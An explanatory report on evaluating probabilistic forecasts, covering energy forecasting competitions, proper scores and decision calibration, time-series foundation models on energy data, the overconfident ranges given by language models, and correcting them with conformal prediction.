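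The competition largely settled how to score such forecasts. Hong, Pinson and colleagues (2020), in *Energy Forecasting*, date the formal adoption of proper scores for probabilistic demand forecasts to this event. *Discussion of Prediction intervals* criticizes one alternative, CWC, which multiplies the average width of the intervals by a penalty for low coverage. Intervals of zero width therefore score zero, the best possible result, however many outcomes they miss.

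The competition did not show how much a better score would improve decisions, because nobody acted on the forecasts. Its organizers later made 12 predictions about the field's next decade. When Hong and colleagues reviewed these in 2020, the only one without much progress was the development of practical error measures for probabilistic forecasts. They also warned that a model with lower errors may not be the more useful one.

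### Forecasts and bids in 2024

Ten years later, another competition had each team submit both forecasts and market bids. Browell, van der Meer and colleagues (2025) report the results in *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024*. Teams forecast the combined output of the Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm and the solar panels of eastern England, with a total capacity of about 3.6 gigawatts. By 09:20 UTC on each of 90 days, they submitted nine quantiles (10%, 20%, up to 90%) for every half-hour of the next day, along with the amount of energy they wanted to sell. The organizers scored the quantiles by average pinball loss and the bids by what they would have earned at actual British prices.

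Of the 66 teams that took part, 24 earned a final rank. The table shows a selection from the leaderboard in *Hybrid Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition* (Browell, 2024).

| Team | Pinball score (MWh) | Forecasting rank | Revenue (£m) | Trading rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVK | 22.18 | 1 | 88.88 | 1 |
| UI BUD | 23.18 | 2 | 88.07 | 4 |
| Rnt | 24.64 | 3 | 88.29 | 2 |
| GEB | 25.16 | 4 | 88.18 | 3 |
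| BridgeForCast | 25.34 | 5 | 87.67 | 6 |
| LSEG Power Team | 25.74 | 6 | 85.71 | 13 |
| Ihubex | 29.22 | 12 | 87.64 | 7 |
| OLPZR | 44.84 | 20 | 85.58 | 14 |
| Organizers' benchmark | 53.58 | – | 82.23 | – |

SVK, a team from the Swedish grid operator, won both tracks. Across all 24 teams, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical order. Among the 12 best forecasters it was only 0.75, so the score was very good at separating strong systems from weak ones but less helpful for choosing among the strong ones. Revenue differed much less than score. SVK's pinball loss was 59% lower than the benchmark's, but its revenue was only 8% higher, since even a poor forecaster gets paid for most of what the farm produces.

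Browell and colleagues estimate that each 1 MWh reduction in pinball score was associated with about £180,000 more revenue (95% confidence interval £110,000 to £250,000). They used only teams scoring below 31 MWh and excluded LSEG Power Team as an outlier. That team is the clearest example of one that forecast well but earned little, so the estimate probably describes teams whose bidding went reasonably well.

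A high rank did not guarantee calibration either. UI BUD came second in forecasting although its quantiles were substantially too high, especially at night.

### One wrong number

One of Team ProbProfit's forecasts, the 40% quantile for the half-hour at 22:00 on 16 May, was so far off that its pinball loss was around 10¹⁴ MWh. This raised the team's average loss for the whole competition to 2.6 billion MWh, the worst of any team. Without this error, the team would have averaged 29.47 MWh and placed 13th among the ranked teams. The error did not affect its bids, which earned £87.52m, more than all but eight of the ranked teams.

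The portfolio can produce at most about 1,800 MWh in half an hour, so a simple range check would have caught the mistake. How much it should count depends on who uses the forecast. A person would ignore such an absurd figure, but software that automatically acted on the 40% quantile might have placed a ruinous order. The organizers kept the error in the official average and published the corrected figure beside it. *Quantile combination for the EEM20 wind power forecasting competition* (Browell et al., 2020) describes an earlier contest that counted only each entrant's best five scores out of six. That rule protects a good forecaster from one slip, but it can also hide the rare failures that matter most when the stakes are high.

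### Why revenue did not simply follow the score

The way the organizers calculated revenue explains much of the difference. Britain settles surpluses and shortages at a single price. The organizers also modelled the effect of a team's own imbalance on that price, lowering it by £0.07 for each MWh of surplus and raising it by the same amount for each MWh of shortage. Let x be the energy sold, y the output, D the day-ahead price and S the imbalance price before this adjustment. Then

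revenue = x × D + (y − x) × (S − 0.07 × (y − x))

With hindsight, the best bid is

x = y − (S − D) / 0.14

A team has to bid before it knows any of these quantities. Because revenue is quadratic in x, the team can maximize its expected revenue by using the same formula with the expected value of each quantity. If it expects to produce 600 MWh and expects the imbalance price to be £7 above the day-ahead price, it should sell 550 MWh.

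A team that wanted the highest average revenue therefore needed to forecast only its expected output, and several teams bid their median forecast. The 10% and 90% quantiles counted towards the pinball score but did not affect that bid. The competition is therefore better evidence for the value of a good central estimate than for that of well-calibrated ranges. The ranges would matter more in a market like the Dutch one, where the best bid is a quantile.

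Large errors also count for more in revenue than in pinball loss. A bid loses £0.07 times the square of its error in MWh, so two misses of 50 MWh cost £350 together, while one miss of 100 MWh and one perfect bid cost £700. The total pinball loss at the median is the same in both cases.

Uncertainty about prices mattered even more. Selling exactly what the portfolio produced would have earned £92.0m, about £3m more than SVK made. Knowing the prices as well would have raised this to £105.2m. No team came close to that because the gap between the two prices is very hard to predict. Even SVK adjusted its bids in the right direction only 56% of the time. But SVK, GEB and Ihubex each made over £500,000 more than they would have by bidding their median forecasts. Browell and colleagues equate this gain to improving the forecasts by more than 10%, and the gain helps explain why Ihubex came 12th in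 forecasting but seventh in trading.

These gains came with more risk. In the worst 5% of half-hours, SVK lost at least £591 each time, compared with £43 for Rnt. A cautious trader might have preferred Rnt's results despite the lower total.

Rnt came second in trading while mostly bidding its median forecast. It used its own AI weather models, and Browell and colleagues suggest that this made its errors less correlated with the price gap. Wind farms tend to produce less than forecast at the same time, which raises the imbalance price, so a forecaster whose errors fall at other times pays less for them. The pinball loss can't measure this advantage because it compares forecasts only with output.

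### Murphy diagrams

A single average score can hide that different users would be better off with different systems. Suppose a factory loses £100 on any day when wind power falls short, unless it has hired a generator. It should hire one whenever the risk of a shortfall exceeds the cost of hiring it divided by £100. There are four equally common kinds of day, with true risks of 1%, 9%, 40% and 80%. System A can't tell the 1% days from the 9% days, and system B can't tell the 40% days from the 80% days.

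| | Risks stated for the four kinds of day | Brier score | Average cost, £3 generator | Average cost, £50 generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 5%, 5%, 40%, 80% | 0.124 | £3.00 | £25.00 |
| System B | 1%, 9%, 60%, 60% | 0.143 | £2.50 | £27.50 |

Both systems are calibrated, and A has the better Brier score. But a factory with a cheap generator should choose B, because it shows when the generator is unnecessary.

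Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, propose a chart called a Murphy diagram that shows such differences. For yes/no events, the horizontal axis shows every cost ratio from 0 to 1. The height of each system's curve shows how much more a user with that ratio would pay, on average, than someone with perfect foresight. In the example, B's curve is lower between 1% and 9%, A's is lower between 40% and 80%, and they are the same everywhere else. A system's Brier score is twice the area under its curve, so the narrow band where B is better hardly affects it.

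If one system's curve is lower everywhere, that system is better under every proper score, whatever the user's costs. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on those costs.

A quantile's level already fixes the cost ratio, so the diagram's horizontal axis instead shows thresholds for a decision, such as whether output will exceed 500 MWh. The area under the curve is the pinball loss. A trader who wants to compare systems across cost ratios can plot the average pinball loss for each quantile level.

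### Decision calibration

A user may also want to know whether one system's probabilities can safely be taken at face value for a particular decision. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) calls a system decision-calibrated if the losses users calculate from its predictions match, on average, the losses they actually incur. This has to hold only for a stated set of loss functions and the decision rules based on them.

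*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) describes two guarantees that ordinary calibration gives every user. "No surprises" means that the user's average loss is what the predictions implied. "No regrets" means that the user could not have done better by acting on the same predictions in another way. Decision calibration is a weaker requirement that aims to provide such guarantees only for a limited set of decisions.

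For example, suppose a system states a 20% risk on half of all days and 60% on the rest, when the true risk is always 40%. The system is badly calibrated, but a factory that can hire a generator for £3 a day loses nothing by trusting it, because the factory would hire the generator every day anyway. If the generator costs £50 a day, the factory hires it only on the "60%" days, paying £50 to avoid an expected loss of £40. On the "20%" days it goes without, expecting to lose £20 on average but actually losing £40. Its average cost is £45 a day, compared with £40 if it never hired the generator.

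*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) measures miscalibration by how much users lose when they trust the forecast. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) separates the loss for one fixed decision from the worst case over all decisions. In the example, the loss is zero for the factory with the £3 generator and £5 a day for the one with the £50 generator. Across all generator prices, the largest loss is close to £10, when the generator costs just over £20 or just under £60.

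For yes/no outcomes, decision calibration is a weaker requirement than ordinary calibration only if the set of decisions is limited. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) proves that a system that is decision-calibrated for every cost ratio is also calibrated in the ordinary sense. Limiting the decisions can reduce the number of cases needed much more when there are many possible outcomes. If a system divides its probability among ten possible diagnoses in steps of 10%, it can give 92,378 different forecasts, and no hospital has enough cases to check each one. A doctor choosing among three treatments with known losses can instead group past cases by the treatment that the forecast favors, then compare predicted and actual losses in each of the three groups.

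A system that passes such a check may still mislead someone with different losses. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* therefore proposes that forecasters state which losses they have covered, so that users can see whether theirs are included. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) extends the idea to nonlinear losses, such as those of investors or doctors who give extra weight to severe outcomes.

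### General and decision-specific scores

The main reason to use a general score is that forecasters often don't know what their users stand to lose from an error. A weather service can't know this for every reader, and even a single trader's cost ratio changes from hour to hour. Scores also tend to be less noisy than profits. In the 2024 competition, teams were rarely more than two places from their final forecasting rank after the first month, while trading results were much more volatile. A test based on revenue may therefore need a longer record to distinguish skill from luck.

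However, *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) notes that every bounded proper score corresponds to a decision problem, so choosing a score means favoring the users who face that problem. The nine quantiles used in 2024 cover users for whom one kind of error is up to nine times as bad as the other. They do not directly test the 99.9% quantile that a grid operator might need.

When the costs are known, a tester can score only the relevant quantile or measure the cost directly, and some forecasters train their models on the decision itself. *A Hybrid Strategy for Aggregated Probabilistic Forecasting and Energy Trading in HEFTCom2024* (Pu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes how team GEB explored this after the competition and found that a model trained for revenue could earn more by shifting its errors in the less costly direction. But such a forecast suits one market's rules and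 could be a poor guide for anyone else.

Forecasters can serve both purposes by publishing their forecasts, the outcomes, and their scores at each quantile level. Each user can then calculate what relying on the system would have cost them. The 2024 organizers published all the submissions, so anyone with a different decision in mind can do this calculation.

### Rules for a fair test

The competitions also fixed several rules in advance that tests of language models often leave open, including which quantile levels to forecast. Every entrant used the same levels, so the organizers could check each one and compare all the teams. If a tester asks a language model only for "a likely range", the tester has no stated probability to compare with how often the range contains the true value.

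Forecasters should commit to their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. The 2014 competition only imitated this, since entrants had to forecast demand figures from 2011. Its organizers banned outside information and threatened to disqualify anyone who used guesses about the data's origin, according to *Towards winning GEFCom2014* (2014). In 2024, teams could use any data because the outcomes did not exist yet. A language model tested on past events may have seen the answers in training, and a ban on outside information can't remove what the model has already learned.

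Each forecaster should also get only one attempt. In the 2012 competition, entrants could submit many times and the platform kept their best score, a practice that *GEFCom2012 load forecasting data* (2016) calls unrealistic. The 2014 platform still displayed best scores, but *Inside Leaderboard* (2014) explains that the organizers looked mainly at each team's first valid entry. A researcher who tries ten prompts on a language model and reports the best result on the same questions makes the same mistake as the 2012 competition.

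How good a score looks also depends on the reference forecast it is compared with. In 2024, 22 of the 24 ranked teams beat the organizers' open benchmark, which didn't account for a cable fault that had reduced the wind farm's maximum output. Only five ranked teams beat quantopia, a more sophisticated system that the organizers also entered. Similarly, a language model that beats a naive guess may still do much worse than an ordinary statistical method.

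Even the ranking method should be settled beforehand. The 2014 organizers had planned to use a trimmed mean, which leaves out extreme scores. *Rating ranking provisional leaderboard GEFCom2014* (2014) replaced it with the weighted improvement over the benchmark after the last round. The new method may well have been fairer, but choosing a method after the scores are known makes favoritism harder to rule out.

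Finally, a test needs a rule for missing forecasts, or entrants can improve their average by skipping the hard cases. In 2014 a team had to beat the benchmark in at least nine of the 12 rounds to be ranked. In 2024 a team could miss up to five days, and the organizers filled the gaps with the benchmark's forecasts. About two thirds of the teams still dropped out, typically after a poor start, so the final ranking mostly covers the more successful ones. Similarly, if a language model declines to answer difficult questions and the tester leaves those questions out, the model may look better than one that attempted them all.

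## Pretrained forecasting models on energy data

Forecasters usually predict a wind farm's output or a region's demand by training a model on its own history. Time-series foundation models don't need this step. They are large neural networks that developers train on a vast collection of series from many fields, then release for use on series the models have never processed. A trader supplies a few weeks of past data and gets quantiles for the next few days. This is attractive for a new wind farm with little history, but such a farm also has no record against which to check the quantiles, so how far to trust them depends on how the model has done on other series.

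### How the models learn to give quantiles

*FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design. The model cuts the past series into short patches, for example of 32 time steps, and turns each patch into a list of numbers that the network can process. In training, it predicts a hidden part of a series from another part.

Many models predict nine quantiles for each future step, from 10% to 90%. Training scores each predicted quantile with the pinball loss for that level and adjusts the network to lower the total loss.

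Because the pinball loss is a proper score, training with it rewards calibration directly, but only on average over the training data. Lettner, El Ashhab and colleagues (2026) stress in *Assessing the Performance–Efficiency Trade-off of Foundation Models in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* that a proper score favours the true distribution only in expectation. A model fitted to limited data, or used after conditions have changed, can still be miscalibrated.

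A chatbot's basic training also uses a proper score, the logarithmic one, but applies it to the next piece of text. When the chatbot writes "between 80 and 120 MW", that training favors a range like those people write in similar passages, whether or not such ranges contain the outcome. The main difference is what gets scored, not the type of network. Chronos, an early foundation model for time series, uses a language model's architecture but replaces words with bins of numerical values, so the score applies to the quantity being forecast.

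### Coverage on 54 energy datasets

Obermeier and colleagues assembled 54 energy series in nine categories, from national demand to single households, and tested six foundation models on them. For comparison, they trained and tuned methods based on decision trees separately on each series. The main one was XGBoost, a standard tool in energy forecasting. Each model made 17,010 forecasts, looking up to 288 steps ahead, or three days for most of the series. The weather inputs generally came from forecasts issued at least nine hours earlier, so the models had only information that a real user would have.

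The researchers divided each model's typical error by the average size of the series. With weather and calendar inputs, the median error on this scale was 0.472 for Chronos-2 and 0.474 for TiRex-2, against 0.611 for XGBoost. The foundation models also had lower errors than XGBoost on the series least likely to have appeared in their training data, at 0.38 for Chronos-2 and 0.36 for TiRex-2, against 0.46. Obermeier had previously worked with the team behind TiRex.

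The table shows how often the 80% intervals contained the outcome. Each figure is the median over all forecasts of that type. The three foundation models had weather and calendar inputs where available.

| Data type | Chronos-2 | TiRex-2 | TimesFM | XGBoost | XGBoost, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National and industrial demand | 93% | 83% | 49% | 16% | 85% |
| Household demand | 77% | 81% | 78% | 44% | 80% |
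| Wind and solar output | 88% | 84% | 71% | 22% | 76% |
| Coal, gas and battery output | 86% | 75% | 44% | 7% | 80% |
| Market prices | 91% | 82% | 54% | 17% | 74% |
| Grid flows | 81% | 79% | 59% | 34% | 72% |
| Heat | 73% | 83% | 75% | 40% | 77% |
| Electric vehicle charging | 79% | 88% | 75% | 34% | 82% |
| Balancing services | 84% | 92% | 58% | 57% | 86% |
| All | 83% | 83% | 65% | 31% | 78% |

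Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 came close to 80% coverage overall without any training on these series. Google's TimesFM was badly overconfident when it had the extra inputs, but its median coverage was 82% when it forecast from the past series alone. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, 2026) describes TimesFM as designed for forecasting a series from its own past, which may explain the difference.

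Median coverage can be high even when a model's intervals miss most outcomes on some days. If the intervals contained every outcome on four days out of five and none on the fifth, average coverage would be 80% and median coverage 100%. Forecasts of national and industrial demand showed a milder version of this pattern. In the worst tenth of forecasts, the intervals contained at most 59% of outcomes for Chronos-2 and 40% for TiRex-2. Chronos-2's median coverage of 93% is therefore weak evidence that its intervals are too wide, and a grid operator would care more about the days with low coverage.

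XGBoost's raw intervals contained the outcome less than a third of the time. Obermeier and colleagues reset the interval widths with conformal prediction, which raised coverage to 78%. The scaled CRPS improved from 0.672 to 0.567, still worse than Chronos-2's 0.447. Recalibration nearly eliminated the error in coverage but closed just under half of the gap with Chronos-2 in overall quality, since changing an interval's width does little for a poorly placed forecast. The researchers recalibrated only the tree methods, so these results don't show how much the foundation models would have gained.

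Fine-tuning, which means training a released model further on the series it will forecast, lowered Chronos-2's error on only 16 of the 54 series. It also made calibration much worse on some of the easiest ones. For German national demand, the error rose about sixfold and coverage of the 80% intervals fell from 94% to 27%. In California, coverage fell from 89% to 24%.

The losses that developers monitor during training kept improving even where the forecasts got worse. Median coverage across all the series was 82% after fine-tuning, slightly closer to 80% than before, so someone who checked only that figure would have concluded that fine-tuning had helped.

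### The direction of error and long horizons

Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined calibration more closely in *Beyond Accuracy*, though not on energy data. They tested five foundation models and two baselines on six datasets covering product reviews, shop sales, blood glucose, heart rate, crime and patents. The baselines were ARIMA, a classical statistical method, and N-BEATS, a neural network trained on each dataset.

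They wanted to separate calibration from accuracy, which scores such as the pinball loss combine. On the glucose data, ranking by a version of that loss would have made ARIMA look like the best-calibrated model when it was not. They used three measures instead:

- Probabilistic calibration error is the average gap between a quantile's stated level and the share of outcomes below it, over the nine levels from 10% to 90%. It can't exceed 0.5.
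- Centered calibration error is stated coverage minus observed coverage, averaged over the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals. A positive value indicates overconfidence.
- Scaled interval width compares the width of the stated intervals with the spread of the data.

The foundation models' calibration error was generally near or below 0.05, and the baselines did worse. On the patents data, however, every model had a large error and was overconfident. Elsewhere the foundation models showed no consistent bias in either direction, while ARIMA and N-BEATS tended to give intervals that were too wide. Adler and colleagues think the likely reason is that the foundation models train on the pinball loss. They contrast these models with text and image models, which are often overconfident.

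The XGBoost baseline in one study had intervals that were far too narrow on energy data, while the ARIMA and N-BEATS baselines in the other had intervals that were too wide on the other datasets. Whether foundation models are found to be better calibrated than conventional methods therefore depends a good deal on which conventional method the researchers chose and how it produced its quantiles.

The foundation models became overconfident when Adler and colleagues fed the models' own forecasts back in as input. Some models can forecast only a limited number of steps at once. To go further, they add their forecast to the past data and continue from there. If the added forecast is a single line, such as the median, the model treats it as observed data, so its forecast of the later steps doesn't account for the uncertainty in the earlier ones.

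For example, suppose a price moves each hour by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of €1. After 64 hours, the standard deviation of the total change is √64, or €8. If a model forecasts 16 hours at a time and feeds back its median, its forecast for the 64th hour includes only the uncertainty from the last 16 hours, a standard deviation of √16, or €4. Its "80%" interval for that hour would contain the price 48% of the time.

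Developers have found ways to carry some of the uncertainty forward. Salesforce's Moirai 2.0 continues separately from each of its quantiles, while Datadog's Toto draws many random continuations and forecasts from each. Adler and colleagues found that random continuations gave better calibration but that both methods still produced overconfident forecasts. With Moirai's method and steps of 16 or 32, the centered calibration error often exceeded 0.15, which means that the four intervals, whose nominal levels average 50%, contained less than 35% of outcomes on average. TiRex and YingLong, which forecast the whole period in one pass, tended to be better calibrated and had no significant bias.

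This probably helps explain why Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 did well on three-day forecasts in the energy tests. Chronos-2 can forecast 1,000 steps in one pass and TiRex-2 can forecast 320, so neither had to use its own forecasts as input. XGBoost did, which may be part of the reason its intervals were so narrow.

### Electricity prices and quantile regression averaging

Lettner and colleagues compared two foundation models with a stronger specialised method on day-ahead electricity prices in the German–Luxembourg market. The foundation models were Moirai and ChronosX, a version of Chronos that accepts extra inputs. The specialised method combined a small neural network called NHITS with quantile regression averaging, which Nowotarski and Weron published in 2015.

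Quantile regression averaging turns several single-figure forecasts into quantiles. Let f₁ to fₖ be the forecasts for a given hour. The stated quantile at level τ is

q = a + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

For each level τ, the method fits a separate constant a and set of weights w by minimising the average pinball loss on past forecasts and outcomes. If prices have exceeded the forecasts by more than €30 one time in ten, the method can place the 90% quantile about €30 above the forecasts. Lettner and colleagues obtained the forecasts by running NHITS repeatedly with slightly different internal settings. They fitted the quantiles on prices from 2023, which they had kept out of the network's training data. This matters because a network's errors are usually smaller on its own training data than on new data.

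The table gives the results for 2024. Each cell shows the CRPS in euros per MWh, then the calibration error, calculated the same way as the first of Adler's measures.

| Method | As released | Trained on German–Luxembourg prices | Trained on 14 neighbouring markets and 30 days of German–Luxembourg prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai | 16.63 / 0.047 | 14.22 / 0.042 | 16.59 / 0.132 |
| ChronosX | 16.25 / 0.063 | 13.86 / 0.076 | 13.64 / 0.079 |
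| NHITS with quantile regression averaging | – | 16.87 / 0.107 | 13.60 / 0.062 |

As released, both foundation models beat a simple reference forecast based on prices at the same hour over the previous 28 days (CRPS 19.90). Their calibration errors were also close to those Adler and colleagues found. Further training on the neighbouring markets nearly tripled Moirai's calibration error and made it overconfident, while the specialised method went from the worst calibration to the best.

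Lettner and colleagues attribute part of that reversal to the separate calibration step. Quantile regression averaging fits its quantiles to recent errors, whereas the foundation models were calibrated only through training. The training data included the energy crisis of 2022, so a model could also have learned price patterns that no longer applied in 2024. These explanations are tentative, because every result comes from a single training run on one market. The researchers treat CRPS differences below about 0.5 as ties, so ChronosX and the specialised method tie in the last column. Their results suggest adding a calibration step to a foundation model, which they recommend for future research.

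### When the weather inputs are forecasts too

Extra inputs can make a pretrained model's forecasts worse. When Lettner and colleagues gave the fine-tuned Moirai additional data such as electricity demand and gas prices, its CRPS worsened from 14.22 to more than 18. The specialised method's CRPS improved from 16.87 to 15.98 with data on demand and generation.

Inputs such as tomorrow's temperature are also uncertain. Kaljevic and colleagues studied this for day-ahead electricity demand in New England, California and the area of an unnamed North American utility. They gave the models the true future inputs, then added increasing amounts of random noise. One unit of noise equals the typical error of a simple statistical forecast of that input. The table shows the average percentage error for California, where the inputs were regional temperatures and the amounts of wind and solar power. TimesNet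 is a neural network the researchers trained from scratch on the same data.

| Future inputs | Chronos-2, as released | Chronos-2, fine-tuned | TimesNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72% | 2.55% | 3.08% |
| Exact | 2.47% | 2.13% | 2.40% |
| Half a unit of noise | 2.76% | 2.32% | 2.43% |
| One unit | 3.25% | 2.60% | 2.50% |
| Five units | 5.65% | 3.75% | 3.72% |

With one unit of noise, the released version of Chronos-2 did worse than with no future inputs because it relied too heavily on the noisy values. The same values still improved TimesNet's forecasts. Fine-tuning lowered Chronos-2's error at every noise level here, unlike in the tests by Obermeier and colleagues, so the effect of fine-tuning evidently depends on the data and the training set-up.

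Kaljevic and colleagues measured only the error of the central forecast, but uncertain inputs can also make intervals too narrow. Suppose a demand forecast has a standard error of 300 MW when the temperature is known exactly, and errors in the temperature forecast independently add 400 MW. The combined standard error is √(300² + 400²), or 500 MW. If a model treats the temperature as certain, its 80% interval extends 384 MW either side of the central forecast and contains the outcome only 56% of the time.

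The energy benchmark by Obermeier and colleagues had more reassuring results. It mostly used real weather forecasts, and median coverage for wind and solar output was still 88% for Chronos-2 and 84% for TiRex-2. One likely reason is that the models' past data also contained archived weather forecasts, so they could infer how output related to forecast weather. In the demand study, only the future inputs were noisy, so the exact past inputs gave the models no sign that the inputs had become less reliable. That noise was also independent from hour to hour, whereas real weather forecasts can be wrong in the same direction all day.

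Using real weather forecasts instead of near-ideal weather data left Chronos-2's error on German demand unchanged, but raised its error by 16% for German solar output and by 61% for the flow on one high-voltage line.

### Using the quantiles on a trading or grid desk

For frequent decisions with modest stakes, a trading desk could reasonably start with the quantiles from Chronos-2 or TiRex-2 as released, provided the model forecasts the whole period in one pass. The wind producer in the Dutch example needed the 73% quantile, which lies between two levels that these models output. An error of a few percentage points in that level would cost little in any one hour.

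The desk should still check the quantile it acts on, because a forecast can have good interval coverage and still be biased. ChronosX, for example, tended to underestimate German prices after training on the neighbouring markets.

This check takes fairly little work. A released model needs no training on the desk's data, so the desk can run it on each day of the past year using only the information available at the time. Dates after the model's release are best, since the model can't have trained on them. For a given hour, the desk can use 365 daily forecasts to estimate how often outcomes exceed the 90% quantile, to within about 3 percentage points if the days are independent. The desk should also examine the model's worst days separately, and repeat the check after fine-tuning the model or adding an input.

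Setting grid reserves is harder because it depends on more extreme quantiles. According to Kaljevic and colleagues, TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2.0 and TiRex provide quantiles only up to 90%, while Chronos-2 goes up to 99%. Chronos-2 could therefore supply a 95% quantile like the one in the Australian reserve rule, but the coverage of its 80% intervals is weak evidence of how accurate that quantile would be. None of these four models provides the 99.95% level that British operators need, so an operator would have to estimate it from its own record of forecast errors.

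## Language models estimating known quantities

People also ask general-purpose language models for ranges, though most of these models were not trained by scoring their ranges against outcomes. The quickest way to check the ranges is to ask about quantities whose true values are already known. A researcher can then compare hundreds of ranges with the true values in a day, without the wait for outcomes that wind and price forecasts require.

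### FermiEval

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduces FermiEval, a test built from 1,000 questions written for Science Olympiad, a US school competition. Fermi questions ask for a rough estimate of something hard to look up, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is a whole power of ten, so 3 stands for 1,000. The researchers asked each model for the lowest and highest plausible powers at four levels of confidence: 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8%. They used 500 questions to work out adjustments and the other 500 for testing.

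The main models were small, cheap ones from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model. On average, their 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly increased coverage. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63% at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Rounding can't explain the shortfall, because a model limited to whole powers of ten should round outward, which would push coverage above the nominal level.

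The interval scores support the same conclusion. Each power of ten by which an interval misses the true value adds 20 points to the score at the 90% level and 200 at the 99% level. The three models' average score rose almost exactly tenfold, from 29.3 at the 90% level to 292.7 at the 99% level, so the misses were about as large at both levels. For a calibrated forecaster with bell-shaped errors, the score would have risen by only 40%.

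Some of the misses may come from errors in the answer key. The key gives 10¹³ for the Pennsylvania question, but covering the state's roughly 119,000 square kilometres with pennies 19 mm across would take about 4 × 10¹⁴. Wrong answers in the key lower coverage at every level, so they could contribute to the plateau. They would have to affect about a third of the questions to explain all of it, which seems unlikely.

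### Tests of newer models

FermiEval's figures are now out of date, but overconfidence also appeared in a test of much stronger models. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 400 questions. The answers were statistics calculated from health, personality and job-market data, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. Coverage was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, 20.0% for GPT-5.2 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

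A percentage is a much finer target than a power of ten, so these results don't show that models got worse. But they show that greater ability hadn't solved the problem by the end of 2025. More reasoning didn't solve it either. At higher effort settings, the intervals were somewhat wider relative to the estimates, but coverage didn't change significantly. In a small trial, web search made Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro less accurate.

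The wording of the questions may have contributed. Hobor and colleagues asked for a "95% confidence interval", a phrase that in published surveys usually refers to sampling error alone. A model that imitates such surveys would give a narrow range even if its estimate was very uncertain. Asking instead for "a range you are 95% sure contains the true value" would test this explanation.

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross et al., 2025) asked models for whole distributions instead of intervals. The 178 quantities were again statistics that probably don't appear in print, such as the average weight of US adults with a particular combination of conditions. The researchers compared each model's CRPS with that of a simple estimate based on five random records. OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the best models tested, did about as well as the simple estimate on company finance (1.01 times its CRPS), slightly worse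 on health (1.17 times) and much worse on jobs and pay (2.42 times).

Combining o4-mini's distributions with data was still useful. Updating its distribution with five records gave a more accurate estimate than the records alone about 70% of the time. An analyst who can obtain even a handful of real cases should combine them with the model's distribution.

### Split conformal prediction

If past questions with known answers are available, split conformal prediction can correct the intervals without any access to the model's workings. Energy forecasters use the same family of methods. The version in FermiEval comes from Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*. For a target coverage of 1 − α, it has four steps:

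1. Collect the model's intervals for n questions with known answers.
2. Give each interval a miss score, max(L − y, y − U), where L and U are its ends and y is the answer. The score is the distance by which the answer lies outside the interval, and it is zero or negative if the answer lies inside.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. Move both ends of every new interval outward by that score. (If the score is negative, the intervals shrink.)

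Suppose a user wants 80% coverage and has nine past questions. On one of them, the model gave an interval of 10⁵ to 10⁷ and the answer was 10¹⁰, so the miss score is 3. The nine sorted scores are −1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the original intervals contained five of the nine answers. The required rank is 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8, and the eighth score is 3. If the model gives 10⁷ to 10⁹ for a new question, the corrected interval extends three powers of ten further at each end, from 10⁴ to 10¹².

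The method relies on the new question being like a random draw from the same pool as the nine old ones. Its miss score is then equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions among the old scores. It therefore has at least an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest old score, in which case the corrected interval contains the answer. This holds even if the model's original intervals are poor.

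In FermiEval, the correction brought coverage close to the nominal level for all three models. It also improved the average interval score at every confidence level for which scores were published.

| Level | Score as stated | Score after correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29.3 | 21.9 | 25% |
| 95% | 59.5 | 43.0 | 28% |
| 99% | 292.7 | 118.8 | 59% |

The abstract gives the reduction at 99% as 54%, which matches the figure for GPT-4o-mini alone.

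Guaranteeing 95% coverage requires at least 19 past questions, 99% requires 99, and 99.8% requires 499. With fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, and only an infinite interval has the guarantee. FermiEval's 500 questions were just enough for 99.8%, and its correction at that level depended entirely on the single largest miss. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 questions for each model and subject, which is too few for a guarantee at the 95% level they used.

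Coverage also varies with which questions happen to be used for calibration. Angelopoulos and Bates give the formula for this variation in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) and suggest about 1,000 calibration questions for most purposes. With that many, true coverage will usually be between 88% and 92% when the target is 90%. By the same formula, a correction that uses 500 questions to target a 1% miss rate will typically produce a true miss rate between 0.4% and 1.8%.

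Hobor and colleagues used a proportional version. They divided each error by the width of the stated interval and took the ratio at the appropriate rank. They then multiplied the stated width by that ratio and extended the new interval that far on each side of the estimate. Coverage rose to near 95% in most groups. The ratios were typically between 2 and 5, which the researchers describe as widening the intervals two to five times. By their formula, though, the new intervals are four to ten times as wide as the originals, because the ratio applies to each side.

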